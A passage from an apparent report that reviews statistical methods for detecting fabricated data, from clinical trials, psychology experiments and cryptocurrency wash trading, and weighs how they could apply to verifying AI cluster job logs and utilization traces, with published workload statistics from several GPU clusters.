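Converting Z back gives one p-value for the whole trial. If the trials are genuine and the assumptions hold, 5% of them should have a combined p-value below 0.05 and another 5% above 0.95. Klang and Olsson (2026) write in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* that after Carlisle questioned one researcher's trials in 2012, an investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers.

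Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals. The combined p-value was within 0.05 of 0 or 1 for 43% of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted, and for 15.2% of the other 5,015, where he expected 10%. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the test flagged 8 of the retracted trials, 7 of them by one researcher, Fujii. It also flagged 82 of the others, where at most one would be expected by chance. Carlisle didn't attribute all of these to fraud, and listed honest errors, correlated characteristics and poor methods among the possible causes.

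Critics objected to two of the method's assumptions. The formula for Z treats the characteristics as independent, but heavier patients also tend to have higher blood pressure. If two groups happen to be alike in weight, they will probably be alike in blood pressure too, and the test counts one coincidence twice. If the z-scores have an average correlation of r, the variance of Z is not 1 but

1 + (k − 1)r

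If seven characteristics have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance of their combined z-score is 2.2, not the 1 expected under independence, and about 27% of genuine trials land in what should be the most extreme 10%. The other objection is that rounding can hide small differences between groups. If the average ages in two groups are 54.26 and 54.34, a table with one decimal place gives 54.3 for both, and a test on the rounded averages gives a p-value of exactly 1.

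Bolland, Gamble and colleagues tested these objections on 13 genuine trials of their own in *Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions* (2019). They confirmed the objection about rounding, which produced too many p-values above 0.9. They suggest comparing suspect trials with p-values calculated from equally rounded genuine data, as *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (2024) does. Correlation seemed harmless, because most pairs of characteristics in the 13 trials were only weakly correlated and the p-values stayed evenly spread even when the researchers strengthened the correlations in simulations.

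This reply doesn't fully answer the objection to Carlisle's method. Bolland and colleagues pooled individual p-values from many simulated trials, and correlation between characteristics doesn't change how often any one p-value is high or low. But it does make the p-values within a trial rise and fall together, which matters when an investigator combines them to judge that trial. In their own simulations, when they selected trials whose groups differed greatly in age and made the correlations strong, the groups also differed in the other characteristics.

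The newest test of the method supports the same conclusion. Klang and Olsson analysed 568 trials, on any subject, that entered a medical database in February 2022. They found that 26.2% were in the extreme 10%, with the excess mostly on one side.

| Assumed correlation between characteristics | Groups too alike (expected 5%) | Groups too different (expected 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% |
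| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% |

A moderate correlation is enough to remove the whole excess of trials that look too regular, but even an implausibly strong correlation leaves some of the excess of dissimilar groups. Mistakes may explain part of that remainder, since about a fifth of the extreme results could come from authors confusing the standard deviation with the standard error. Klang and Olsson recommend the method for choosing which trials to examine more closely, but stress that it can't identify the cause of a strange result.

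This method doesn't suit any field of a job log or utilization trace, because it requires randomly formed groups and schedulers don't assign jobs at random.

### Last digits and triplicate counts

In *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, Pitt and Hill (2013) suspected a research specialist in a radiation-biology laboratory of inventing cell counts. (Helene Hill is not the Hill of the theorem on Benford's law.) Unlike most investigators, they had a large amount of reference data from the same laboratory, so they could compare his notebooks with those of nine colleagues who had done the same or very similar experiments.

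The researchers exposed hamster cells to radioactive material, placed samples in dishes and counted the resulting colonies by hand. They prepared three dishes for each treatment and averaged the three counts. Someone who wants a particular average can write it down as one of the counts, then get the other two by adding and subtracting roughly the same amount. One entry in the specialist's notebook reads 93, 100 and 86. The average is 93, and the other two counts are 7 above it and 7 below.

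Genuine triples sometimes contain their average too, so Pitt and Hill calculated how often to expect this. They modelled the three counts as independent draws from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events. The probability that a triple contains its rounded average peaks at about 40%, when the expected count is 3, and falls below 14% when the expected count is 100. Adding up the probabilities for all the triples gives the number expected to contain their average.

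| Colony counts | Triples | Expected to contain their average | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1,343 | 220.3 | 690 |
| Nine colleagues | 572 | 107.8 | 109 |

The specialist's total is 35 standard deviations above the expected number. The colleagues' total almost exactly matches the prediction, which shows that the Poisson model describes genuine counts from this laboratory.

The last digits of the specialist's readings also differed from his colleagues'. The researchers counted the cells in each sample with a machine called a Coulter counter and copied the number it displayed, typically hundreds or thousands, into their notebooks. Nobody can control such a number to the last digit, so all ten digits should be about equally common. Among the specialist's 5,155 readings, 730 ended in 2 and only 335 in 4. The chi-square statistic was 456, far above the cutoff of 16.9, while his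 colleagues' 2,942 readings gave 16.0, just below it. The last two digits should match, as in 1,477, in a tenth of readings. They matched in 12.3% of the specialist's readings and 9.9% of his colleagues'.

The last digits of the colleagues' colony counts are unusually even. Their chi-square is 1.65 where 9 is expected, and chance produces a set of digits this even only about once in 250 times. Pitt and Hill treat this as a pass, which seems right because they ran many tests, and anyone who looks for results that are too even as well as too uneven will sometimes find one in honest data. The specialist's results are far more extreme and appear in several kinds of test. Pitt and Hill concluded that his data were not genuine.

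The last-digit test suits the seconds in a job's start and end times. The test for triples would also work on the power readings of chips that share a job, because a forger might make up those readings around a chosen average.

### The wrong shape and missing round numbers

Random number generators produce each last digit about equally often, but in some data this pattern is a sign of fabrication. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods that Simonsohn writes with two colleagues, published an analysis of a famous experiment on honesty. An insurance company had asked customers to report the mileage on their cars and to sign a statement of honesty at either the top or the bottom of the form. Across 13,488 policies, those who signed at the top seemed to have driven 10.3% further, which suggested that they had been more honest.

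The distance each car had travelled was its new odometer reading minus an older one on file. Most people drive a moderate amount and a few drive a great deal, so a graph of distances should have a hump and a long tail. In this data set, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was equally common. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no difference between the distances and a flat distribution (p = 0.84). There were 1,339 cars between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none above 50,000. Data Colada could think of no innocent process that would produce this shape, but a spreadsheet formula that adds a random number between 0 and 50,000 to the old reading would produce it.

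The digits supported this explanation. Customers wrote their mileage by hand, and many people round when they do this, writing 17,500 instead of 17,498. The older readings contained many multiples of 100 and 1,000. In the new readings, these round numbers were no more common than any others, as if thousands of people had copied their odometers exactly.

Smeesters's data had a similar gap. In one of his studies, participants stated the most they would pay for each of two T-shirts. About 20% of the prices were multiples of five, the share expected from random numbers. Simonsohn found a higher share in every other study of prices that he checked, including his own replication with the same shirts.

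Evenly distributed last digits were a sign of genuine data in the radiation laboratory, where real readings came from a machine, but a sign of fabrication in the mileage data, where real figures were people's estimates.

The time limit is the field in a job log most like the handwritten mileage, because users type it and probably round it. The distribution of invented durations could have the wrong shape.

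### Averages that are arithmetically impossible

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) finds averages that are impossible, whereas the methods so far find data that are improbable. If 12 people give their ages in whole years, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a whole number of twelfths. Enago's *Here’s How You Can Identify Errors in Your Research Data* gives the example of a reported average of 20.95. Multiplying by 12 gives 251.4, and the nearest possible totals, 251 and 252, give averages of 20.92 and 21.00.

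The test works best on small groups. With n people and two decimal places, only n of every 100 possible endings can occur, as long as n is below 100. An average that someone made up without checking therefore fails with a probability of about

1 − n/100

or 88% for 12 people and 20% for 80. From 100 people upwards, every ending is possible and the test finds nothing.

Brown and Heathers, in *The GRIM Test*, examined 260 recent psychology articles, of which 71 contained averages they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. Fraud probably does not account for all 36. A misprint, or a participant who skipped a question, can also produce an impossible average, so the test shows that a number is wrong but not why.

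The test would apply to the utilization column of a trace only if inspectors receive averages over fewer than about 100 readings. The five readings in the example average 87.6%, and no five whole percentages could average 87.5%.

### Duplicated rows

Copied records look realistic, so investigators have to check how closely they resemble the originals. Data Colada compared estimates of the size of a coin from two experiments, one with 25 participants and one with 24. Sorted from smallest to largest, the two lists were identical except that the longer one had one extra estimate, a 5. Random samples from the same data almost never matched so closely.

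A careful forger will alter copied data. In the mileage file, Data Colada noticed that the older readings for customers' first cars were in two fonts, with exactly 6,744 in each. Rows in one font appeared to be copies of rows in the other, with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added to each reading. A copied reading didn't have to match its original, so a search for identical values could have missed the copying.

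Customers with several cars made the copying visible. The file had 22 customers in the original font with readings for four cars. Each had a counterpart in the second font whose four readings were all higher, by less than 1,000 miles each. Coincidence could explain one such match, but not all 22. Data Colada also ran a million simulations that made the two halves of the data as alike as possible, by sorting randomly drawn readings and assigning them alternately to each font. None produced halves as similar as those in the real file. The copies also lacked the originals' round numbers, because adding a random amount to 40,000 rarely gives another multiple of 1,000.

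Data Colada had no doubt that someone had fabricated the data, but couldn't tell from the evidence who had done it. The possibilities included one of the study's authors, a member of that author's laboratory and an employee of the insurer.

Inspectors can find copied jobs in a log by comparing duration, waiting time, chip count and time limit together, because these stay the same when a forger moves a copied job to a new date. A copied trace would likewise repeat its sensor readings. Genuine jobs can also resemble each other, particularly when a cluster runs the same evaluation every night, so inspectors would need reference data to know how many near-matches to expect.

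## How well do the tests work when the truth is known?

The tests that exposed Smeesters and the radiation laboratory's specialist may miss most other forgers. Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from the famous cases because those include only forgers who were caught. They need data they already know to be false. Psychologists obtained some by asking colleagues to fabricate data, and hackers provided more when they leaked a Bitcoin exchange's records.

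### Psychologists who fabricated data on request

Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, describes two experiments first reported in a 2019 working paper, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*. In one, 39 psychology researchers fabricated results about anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. In the classic demonstration, people first say whether African countries make up more or less than a given percentage of the United Nations, then estimate the actual percentage. People given 10% estimated 25% on average, and those given 65% estimated 45%.

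Each participant fabricated four anchoring studies, on subjects such as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. For each study they typed the means and standard deviations of four groups: men and women who had seen a low or a high number. The results had to show an anchoring effect but no difference between the sexes, and a spreadsheet showed a tick when they did. Participants could earn $30, and the three whose data were hardest to detect could win another $50. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories in Many Labs, a project that repeats well-known psychology experiments at many sites. These laboratories shared their raw data and had little to gain from faking them.

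The other experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. They take longer when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. Each of 28 researchers invented data for 25 imaginary people, giving each person a mean response time and a standard deviation for matching colours, and another pair for conflicting colours. Another Many Labs project supplied 21 genuine data sets.

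The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the main tests (chance gives 0.5). Where a row has two values or a range, the researchers applied the test to more than one measure.

| Experiment | What the test looks for | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Groups that should be alike are too alike | 0.50–0.52 |
| Anchoring | Standard deviations too similar, all groups pooled | 0.26, 0.54 |
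| Anchoring | Standard deviations too similar, only like groups compared | 0.76, 0.83 |
| Anchoring | Effect too large | 0.73–0.76 |
| Stroop | First digits of means depart from Benford's law | 0.02, 0.04 |
| Stroop | First digits of standard deviations depart from Benford's law | 0.16, 0.55 |
| Stroop | Last digits uneven | 0.38–0.51 |
| Stroop | Unusual correlations between measures | 0.55–0.83 |
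| Stroop | Effect too large | 0.98 |
| Stroop | Unusual spread of standard deviations | 1.00 |

The test for large effects worked because the forgers exaggerated the effects. The median anchoring effect was 0.89 in the fabricated studies and 0.66 in the genuine ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Only three of the 28 fabricated Stroop effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. This test has no obvious counterpart for a job log, because a developer who invents jobs isn't trying to demonstrate an effect.

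The test of standard deviations, which resembles the one that exposed Sanna, could be applied to a log, but its results depended heavily on how the researchers set it up. They originally planned to pool all 16 groups from the four anchoring studies, which treated answers in miles and answers in births as if they had the same spread. At a 1% threshold, this test flagged none of the 75 data sets with one measure of similarity and all 75 with another. The researchers then compared only groups that had answered the same question after seeing the same number. This version flagged nine of the 39 fabricated data sets and none of the genuine ones.

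Part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers tried 28 versions of the test and had planned only one of them in advance. The test raised no false alarms on the 36 genuine data sets, but with so few, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 8%. Pooling one-minute evaluations with week-long training runs in a job log would be equivalent to the original mistake.

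In the Stroop experiment, the same kind of test ranked every fabricated data set as more suspicious than every genuine one. But a conventional 5% threshold would have flagged all 49 data sets, because even the genuine ones had p-values of 0.006 or less. Hartgerink therefore recommends always comparing suspect data with genuine data of the same kind, and declines to propose general thresholds.

Of these tests, the correlation test comes closest to testing a log's joint structure. People who respond slowly on average also tend to vary more from one response to the next, and a forger may not know this or may find it hard to reproduce. The correlation between a person's mean and standard deviation gave areas of 0.82 and 0.83, while the correlation between the two standard deviations gave only 0.55. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 21 genuine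 data sets both to estimate the normal correlation and to check whether the test would pass genuine data.

Combining tests did not reliably help. The planned combination for the anchoring data had an area under the ROC curve of 0.58, and with a 1% threshold it flagged 19 fabricated data sets and 16 genuine ones. For the Stroop data, a combination reached 0.96, slightly below the best single test. Uninformative tests weaken a combined score, and an investigator may not know in advance which tests are uninformative.

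### Why the digit tests failed

Response times don't follow Benford's law. Almost nobody can respond within 50 milliseconds and few people take longer than 2,000, so mean response times fall in a narrow range. With a 1% threshold, the first-digit test flagged the means in all 28 fabricated data sets and in all 21 genuine ones.

The areas of 0.02 and 0.04 are far worse than chance. When a fabricated data set was compared with a genuine one, the genuine one nearly always looked more suspicious. The forgers had spread their means more widely, which brought the first digits closer to the law. An investigator who treated a better fit as a sign of fabrication would have been right almost every time, but only someone who had already seen genuine response times would know to do this.

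With a 5% threshold, the last-digit test flagged at most two of the 28 fabricated data sets and two of the 21 genuine ones. The forgers' last digits were spread almost evenly, contrary to what the researchers expected. Each test also had only 25 fabricated numbers, while Hartgerink gives 50 as the minimum for ten possible digits. For the forger in the earlier last-digit example, having 25 numbers instead of 100 would lower the detection rate from 35% to about 11%. The experiment is therefore little help in predicting how the test would perform on thousands of hand-typed end times in a job log.

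### Do random number generators help a forger?

Eleven of the 39 participants who fabricated anchoring studies used random number generators, as did 19 of the 28 who fabricated Stroop data. Judging by the areas under the curve, using a generator gave no consistent advantage.

| Test | Forgers who used a generator | Other forgers |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: effect too large (average of four studies) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
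| Anchoring: standard deviations too similar | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Stroop: effect too large | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Stroop: spread of standard deviations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stroop: correlation of mean and standard deviation, matching colours | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Stroop: correlation of mean and standard deviation, conflicting colours | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Stroop: last digits (average of four measures) | 0.44 | 0.38 |

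Fabricated anchoring effects were harder to detect when the forger used a generator, perhaps because these forgers exaggerated less. Using a generator made no difference to the two best tests of the Stroop data, probably because the forger still has to decide how much random variation it should produce. Genuine standard deviations in the Stroop task were larger and more varied than the forgers assumed, and a generator set to match those assumptions reproduces the error. The groups are small and the participants chose their own methods, so the differences may also be due to chance or to the skill of those who chose a generator.

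### Trades written by machines

A developer who needed thousands of false rows would probably write a program to produce them. Programs also do much of the *wash trading* on cryptocurrency exchanges, in which a trader buys from and sells to the same person, usually themselves, to make the market look busier than it is. Exchanges have had a motive to encourage wash trading or do it themselves, because ranking websites used to list them by trading volume.

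Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, examined 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges in the second half of 2019. Three of the exchanges held a licence from New York State, and the researchers classed the other 26 as unregulated. They applied three tests:

- **First digits.** They compared the first digits of trade sizes with Benford's law. Because chi-square grows with the number of records, they calculated it from the digits' frequencies instead of their counts.
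- **Round sizes.** People round the sizes of their trades, as they round their mileage, while programs that choose random sizes don't. On the licensed exchange Bitstamp, 16.4% of Bitcoin trades between 0.015 and 0.025 were for exactly 0.02, while the most common unrounded size in that range accounted for 2.5%.
- **Tail shape.** Trade sizes are heavy-tailed. In many financial markets the share of trades larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x<sup>−α</sup>, where α lies between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, doubling x divides the share by about 2.8.

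| Exchanges | First digits abnormal for at least one currency | No preference for round sizes in any currency | Tail exponent outside 1–2 for every currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 licensed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 unregulated, more web traffic | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 unregulated, less web traffic | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Cong and colleagues also used round sizes to estimate how much of the trading was fake. On the licensed exchanges, about 30% of trades were for round amounts. In a simplified version of their method, an exchange with 10 units of round volume should have about 23 units of genuine unrounded volume (10 × 70/30). If it reports 90 unrounded units, the other 67 are presumably fake. Using their full method, they estimated that 77.5% of all volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake. When they used two licensed exchanges to estimate fake trading on the third, the estimates averaged less than 5%.

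Nobody knows which of the 448 million trades were fake, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the tests. The estimate assumes that genuine customers of unregulated exchanges round their trades as often as customers of licensed ones. Adjusting for differences such as an exchange's age and popularity lowers the estimated average fake share on unregulated exchanges from over 70% to about 61%.

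### The leaked records of Mt. Gox

The Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in February 2014, and hackers published its internal records, which, unlike public trading data, identify the buyer and seller in each trade. In *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, Aloosh and Li (2023) found that the same account was both buyer and seller in 115,275 of about 8 million trades. These self-trades all took place between June 2011 and May 2013 and made up 2.1% of trades in that period. Aloosh and Li then applied the published tests separately to the self-trades and to the remaining trades.

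| Test | Self-trades | Other trades |
|---|---|---|
| First digits: chi-square against Benford's law | 69.7 | 7.9 |
| Round sizes: comparisons that show a preference for them | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Ten-minute volumes: distance from a lognormal distribution | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Ten-minute volumes: abrupt lasting shifts per month (*structural breaks*) | 7.3 | 0 |
| Tail exponent, by two methods | 1.88, 1.58 | 2.67, 2.05 |

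The first four tests gave results in the right direction. The self-trades failed the Benford's law test, with a chi-square far above the 5% cutoff of 15.5, and the other trades passed. However, the test of round sizes worked only after Aloosh and Li changed it. The original definition of a round size suited 2019, when a Bitcoin cost around $10,000. In the Mt. Gox period, the price ranged from about $1 to $400 and trades varied enormously in size, so neither group showed a preference for round sizes under that definition. Aloosh and Li then used larger round units for larger trades. They already knew which trades were self-trades when they made this change, so the result may overstate how well the test would have worked for someone who didn't know.

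The lognormal and structural-break results may be partly due to the small number of self-trades. The period contains about 100,000 ten-minute intervals, with an average of about one self-trade and 54 other trades in each. A series with as few events as the self-trades is jumpy and unlikely to fit a smooth curve, whatever its origin. A random 2% of the genuine trades would be equally sparse and might fail the same tests.

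Aloosh and Li report that the tail test gave the wrong result, with the self-trades' exponents in the range expected of genuine trades and the other trades' exponents outside it. Cong and colleagues reply that Mt. Gox was unusual, with many tiny self-trades and a volatile Bitcoin price, and that investigators should combine several tests. There may be a simpler explanation. The formula that Aloosh and Li print for one of their estimates gives the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by 1 than the exponent α in the rule for the share of trades above x. They fitted the other estimate to the density too. If neither estimate was corrected, the test gave the right result, because subtracting 1 puts the other trades inside the expected range (1.67 and 1.05) and the self-trades outside it (0.88 and 0.58).

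### False records mixed with genuine ones

An inspector would see the false rows of a job log mixed in with the real ones. Aloosh and Li also tested mixed data, comparing whole days that included self-trades with days that had none, and the tests no longer worked. Chi-square for the first digits was 8.5 on days with self-trades and 4.7 on days without, so both groups passed easily. The test of round sizes pointed the wrong way. It found a preference for round sizes, which it treats as a sign of genuine trading, in 11 of 12 comparisons on days with self-trades but in only five of 12 on the other days.

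The first-digit test fails because the false records are too small a share of the log. If 2.1% of records are false and the rest follow Benford's law, each digit's frequency in the whole log differs from the law by only 2.1% as much as it does among the false records. Chi-square squares these differences, so it is about 0.04% of what it would be if the same number of records were all false. A large enough log could still reveal such a small difference, but genuine logs would differ from the law by more than that.

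Shorter periods gave better results. Aloosh and Li tried to identify the ten-minute intervals that contained at least one self-trade. Self-trades were typically small and added to the number of trades, so the researchers built an index from trade size and trade count. For each interval, the index counts how many intervals in an earlier 24-hour period had both fewer trades and a larger median trade size. The index did better than chance. So did first digits, unrounded sizes and distance from a lognormal distribution, but none of them clearly beat the index, and combining all four measures added almost nothing. The researchers published ROC curves without the areas under them, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the psychology experiments. A version of the index that used hourly totals was much less accurate, which suggests that inspectors would lose information if a developer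 gave them only summaries.

Part of the index's success may come from the task, which was to identify intervals containing at least one self-trade. If self-trades were scattered at random among the others, an interval with ten trades would have a 19% chance of containing at least one, and an interval with 100 trades an 88% chance. An index that picks out busy intervals would therefore do better than chance even if it did not distinguish self-trades from genuine ones.

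### Why trades and response times gave different results

First digits separated self-trades from other trades at Mt. Gox but were misleading for response times, mainly because the genuine data differed in range. Trades at Mt. Gox ranged from a hundred-millionth of a Bitcoin to more than 34,000 Bitcoins, and their first digits came close to Benford's law. The first digits of genuine mean response times don't follow the law closely, so genuine data normally fails the test.

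The false records also differed. The psychologists tried to invent plausible values, and their wide spread of response times happened to suit Benford's law. Whoever made the self-trades at Mt. Gox had no reason to imitate the sizes of genuine trades, because the public could not see who was trading. Half of the self-trades were for 0.01 Bitcoin or less, while the median for other trades was 0.62. A program that repeated a few small sizes would produce very uneven first digits.

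Forgers can correct this kind of carelessness. Cong and colleagues note that few people were applying Benford's law to cryptocurrency in 2019, and that wash traders may have adapted since. A program can draw trade sizes or job durations from a Benford distribution as easily as from any other.

### The missing trial on cluster logs

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which forgers fabricate an AI cluster's job logs or utilization traces and testers try to identify the fakes. The detection rates for such records are unknown, and we can't infer them from the results in psychology and cryptocurrency. Even the Mt. Gox records are only a loose parallel, because the exchange really did match the orders in a self-trade. The closest equivalent on a cluster would be a dummy job that someone ran to fill the log, not a row describing a job that never ran.

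Researchers could run such a trial with existing methods. The forgers would need more resources than the psychologists who fabricated Stroop data had, because a developer would have years of its own genuine logs to imitate and could run every published test before handing anything over. Some of those psychologists did start from real data, and Hartgerink notes that detection worked well overall, but the Stroop researchers didn't examine those cases separately. The forgers in the new trial should invent, relabel, copy, alter and delete rows, and hide their changes in otherwise genuine logs.

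Genuine logs may be harder to obtain than false ones. To show with 95% confidence that a test's false positive rate is below 1%, researchers would have to run it on about 300 genuine logs that they hadn't used to design it, and get no false alarms. Three hundred monthly logs from one cluster would cover 25 years, so researchers would need logs from many sites or logs that cover shorter periods. But consecutive weekly logs from one cluster often contain the same users and projects, so 300 of them would provide less evidence than 300 independent logs.

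## What do genuine job durations, sizes and outcomes look like?

Several operators of AI clusters have published statistics from their job logs, and some have released the logs themselves. Inspectors could use this data to learn what genuine records contain and how much they vary between clusters.

### A cluster used by one project

The closest public match to a laboratory's own cluster is SAKURAONE, which the Japanese company SAKURA internet built from 100 machines with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, describe a single project that used it from December 2024 to March 2025 to train existing language models further for medical use. A few large jobs used most of the chip-hours:

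| Machines per job | Share of jobs | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 2–4 | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 5–16 | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| 17 or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

The average job in the bottom row used about 950 times as many chip-hours as the average job in the top row. Most jobs ended within tens of minutes, but 13.6% of the jobs on 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week. The forbidden job imagined earlier, which held 128 chips for a week, would be slightly smaller than the smallest of these longer jobs.

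Jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the chip-hours, and few chip-hours went to jobs that finished normally. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers rarely know in advance how many training steps a model needs, so they set a high maximum and stop the job when the model no longer improves. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but used only 0.3% of the chip-hours, because most of them failed early.

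Because of these proportions, small jobs largely determine the result of any test that gives every row equal weight, as digit tests do. A developer could therefore leave the small jobs untouched and falsify a few large ones, so inspectors should examine the large jobs separately.

### Older logs from larger clusters

The best-known older log comes from Philly, a Microsoft service for training AI models. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 of its jobs from the last three months of 2017. About 30% of the jobs failed or were stopped by users, and about 0.5% ran for more than a week. Jobs that used more GPUs tended to run longer.

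Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, studied Helios, a group of four clusters at the AI company SenseTime, over six months of 2020. About 1.58 million jobs used AI chips. Their median duration was 206 seconds and their mean was 6,652 seconds, which is a sign of a heavy-tailed distribution. If the durations were lognormal, the standard deviation of their natural logarithms would be

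√(2 ln(6,652/206)) ≈ 2.6

A lognormal distribution with this spread has 73% of jobs below 1,000 seconds, close to the roughly three quarters that Hu and colleagues report, so it approximates the shorter jobs well. If it also fit the longest jobs, the 0.4% that lasted more than two and a half days would account for half of all running time.

A spread of 2.6 is wider than the widest case in the earlier Benford table, so the leading digits of these durations could follow Benford's law closely if the distribution is smooth. This is an inference from two summary figures, and only a test on the log itself could confirm it. The test would have to leave out jobs that used no AI chips, because on one of the four clusters nearly 90% of those jobs ran for one second and so have a leading digit of 1.

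*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers jobs from March to August 2023 on Seren and Kalos, two clusters for developing language models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's datacentre, Acme. The median job lasted two minutes on both clusters. On Kalos, jobs with 256 or more chips used over 96% of the chip-hours. Evaluations, which measure how well a model performs, made up 92.9% of Kalos jobs but used only 0.8% of the chip-hours. Pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of the chip-hours. Kalos ran about 20,000 jobs on AI chips in the six months, so only about 640 rows are pretraining jobs, few enough for inspectors to read them all.

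| Cluster | Period | Chips | Duration of jobs | Share of chip-hours used by large jobs | Share of chip-hours used by failed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURAONE | 2024–25 | 800 | Mostly within tens of minutes | 136 or more chips: 73.3% | 0.3% |
| Acme (Seren, Kalos) | 2023 | 4,704 | Median 2 minutes | 256 or more chips: over 96% (Kalos) | About 10% |
| Helios | 2020 | 6,416 | Median 3.4 minutes, mean 1.8 hours | 8 or more chips: about 60% | 9.3% |
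| Philly | 2017 | 2,490 | Mean 7.9 hours | Not reported | Over a third |

### Why the logs don't share one signature

Failures that used a lot of computing time were far more common at Philly than at SAKURAONE, so a genuine log from either cluster would look abnormal to inspectors who used the other as reference data. Part of the difference comes from how jobs were counted. Philly automatically retried failed jobs and added the attempts together, so its longest job appears to have lasted about 60 days, although the successful attempt took only about 25. Hu and colleagues calculate that counting each attempt as a separate job reduces the mean duration from 28,329 seconds to 17,398. They also counted jobs that timed out as failures, while SAKURAONE's log lists as cancelled some jobs that people stopped by hand after hardware faults.

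At Acme, the most common cause of failure was a type error, a programming mistake that typically stopped a job within 20 seconds. Faults in NVLink, which connects the chips inside a machine, typically took more than two and a half hours to appear, and the median job they stopped used 896 chips. Faults in hardware and other infrastructure caused only 11% of the failures but 82% of the chip-hours lost to failure. The chip-hours a cluster loses to failure therefore depend heavily on how many long jobs its hardware interrupts. A fabricated log that gave failed jobs the same durations as completed ones would lack this pattern.

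The share of chip-hours that goes to large jobs varies between clusters. At PAI, an Alibaba cluster that both trained models and served them to users, single-chip jobs took over 68% of the chip-hours in 2020. By contrast, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 73 days of a campaign to train one large model on 63 machines with 504 chips. 60-machine jobs occupied that cluster for 96.6% of the time, and the longest ran for more than nine days.

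Most jobs at Philly, Helios, PAI, Acme and SAKURAONE are small. Fewer than 7% of jobs at the first four used more than eight chips, compared with 23% at SAKURAONE. A forger could learn from any of the publications about these clusters that most jobs should be short and small, so this pattern is only weak evidence that a log is genuine.

Outcomes may be more useful, because a forger might mark most large jobs as completed. At Helios, users cancelled about 70% of jobs with 64 or more chips, and fewer than a quarter completed. Large jobs can also take many attempts to reach training. In Lablup's log, only 13 of 104 manually started jobs did so. A log in which large jobs usually start on the first attempt and run to completion would differ from both logs, though a well-run cluster with stable software might produce one.

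### A site's own past as reference data

Comparing a log with earlier records from the same cluster avoids many of these differences, because the machines, users and definitions are more likely to be the same. On each Helios cluster, the mix of sizes among multi-chip jobs changed little from month to month, while the number of single-chip jobs fluctuated widely. One cluster, Saturn, ran almost twice as many jobs in July 2020 as in May or June, yet the share of its chips in use stayed between 81% and 85%. Inspectors comparing two months should therefore give more weight to the multi-chip jobs than to the total number of jobs.

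A cluster's earlier logs can also be a misleading baseline, because genuine workloads change. At SAKURAONE, researchers regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 machines from mid-January to early March. From mid-February they ran more and more jobs on 3 to 16 machines, as the project moved from broad training to fine-tuning for particular tasks. Comparing January with March would show a large change unrelated to falsification.

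Changes in equipment and rules have similar effects. *Experience with using the Parallel Workloads Archive* (Feitelson, Tsafrir and Krakov, 2014) describes a public collection of logs from supercomputers and other large shared systems, produced between 1993 and 2012. The French machine Curie started with 11,520 processor cores and later gained another 80,640. In an example from outside the collection, a new scheduling method at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made large jobs easier to run from March 1996. By October, the share of resources going to 32-processor jobs had fallen by two thirds, while the share going to jobs with 64, 128 and 256 processors had more than doubled.

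An honest operator should be able to explain such a change, for instance with an invoice for new machines. The developer also supplies the earlier records and may have falsified them, which is a harder problem. Those records are most useful if inspectors obtained them before the developer had a reason to cheat.

### Marks left by users and rules

Job sizes tend to be powers of two, though this depends on the site. These sizes were so dominant at Helios that Hu and colleagues left out all others when they compared outcomes by size. Intrepid, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, enforced the pattern by dividing its processors into blocks of these sizes, with a minimum of 256 or 2,048 cores depending on the rack. A job that needed fewer still received a whole block. In Lablup's log, however, the usual job had 480 chips, because the operators kept three of the 63 machines as spares.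 A 512-chip job would not have fit on the cluster.

The time limits that users request are even more concentrated. Tsafrir (2006), in *Modeling, Evaluating, and Improving the Performance of Supercomputer Scheduling*, counted the different limits in logs from four supercomputers. At the Cornell Theory Center (CTC), users submitted 77,222 jobs but requested only 265 different limits.

| Supercomputer log | Values that cover 50% of jobs | Values that cover 75% | Values that cover 90% |
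|---|---|---|---|
| CTC SP2 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| SDSC SP2 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| KTH SP2 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| SDSC Blue | 3 | 8 | 23 |

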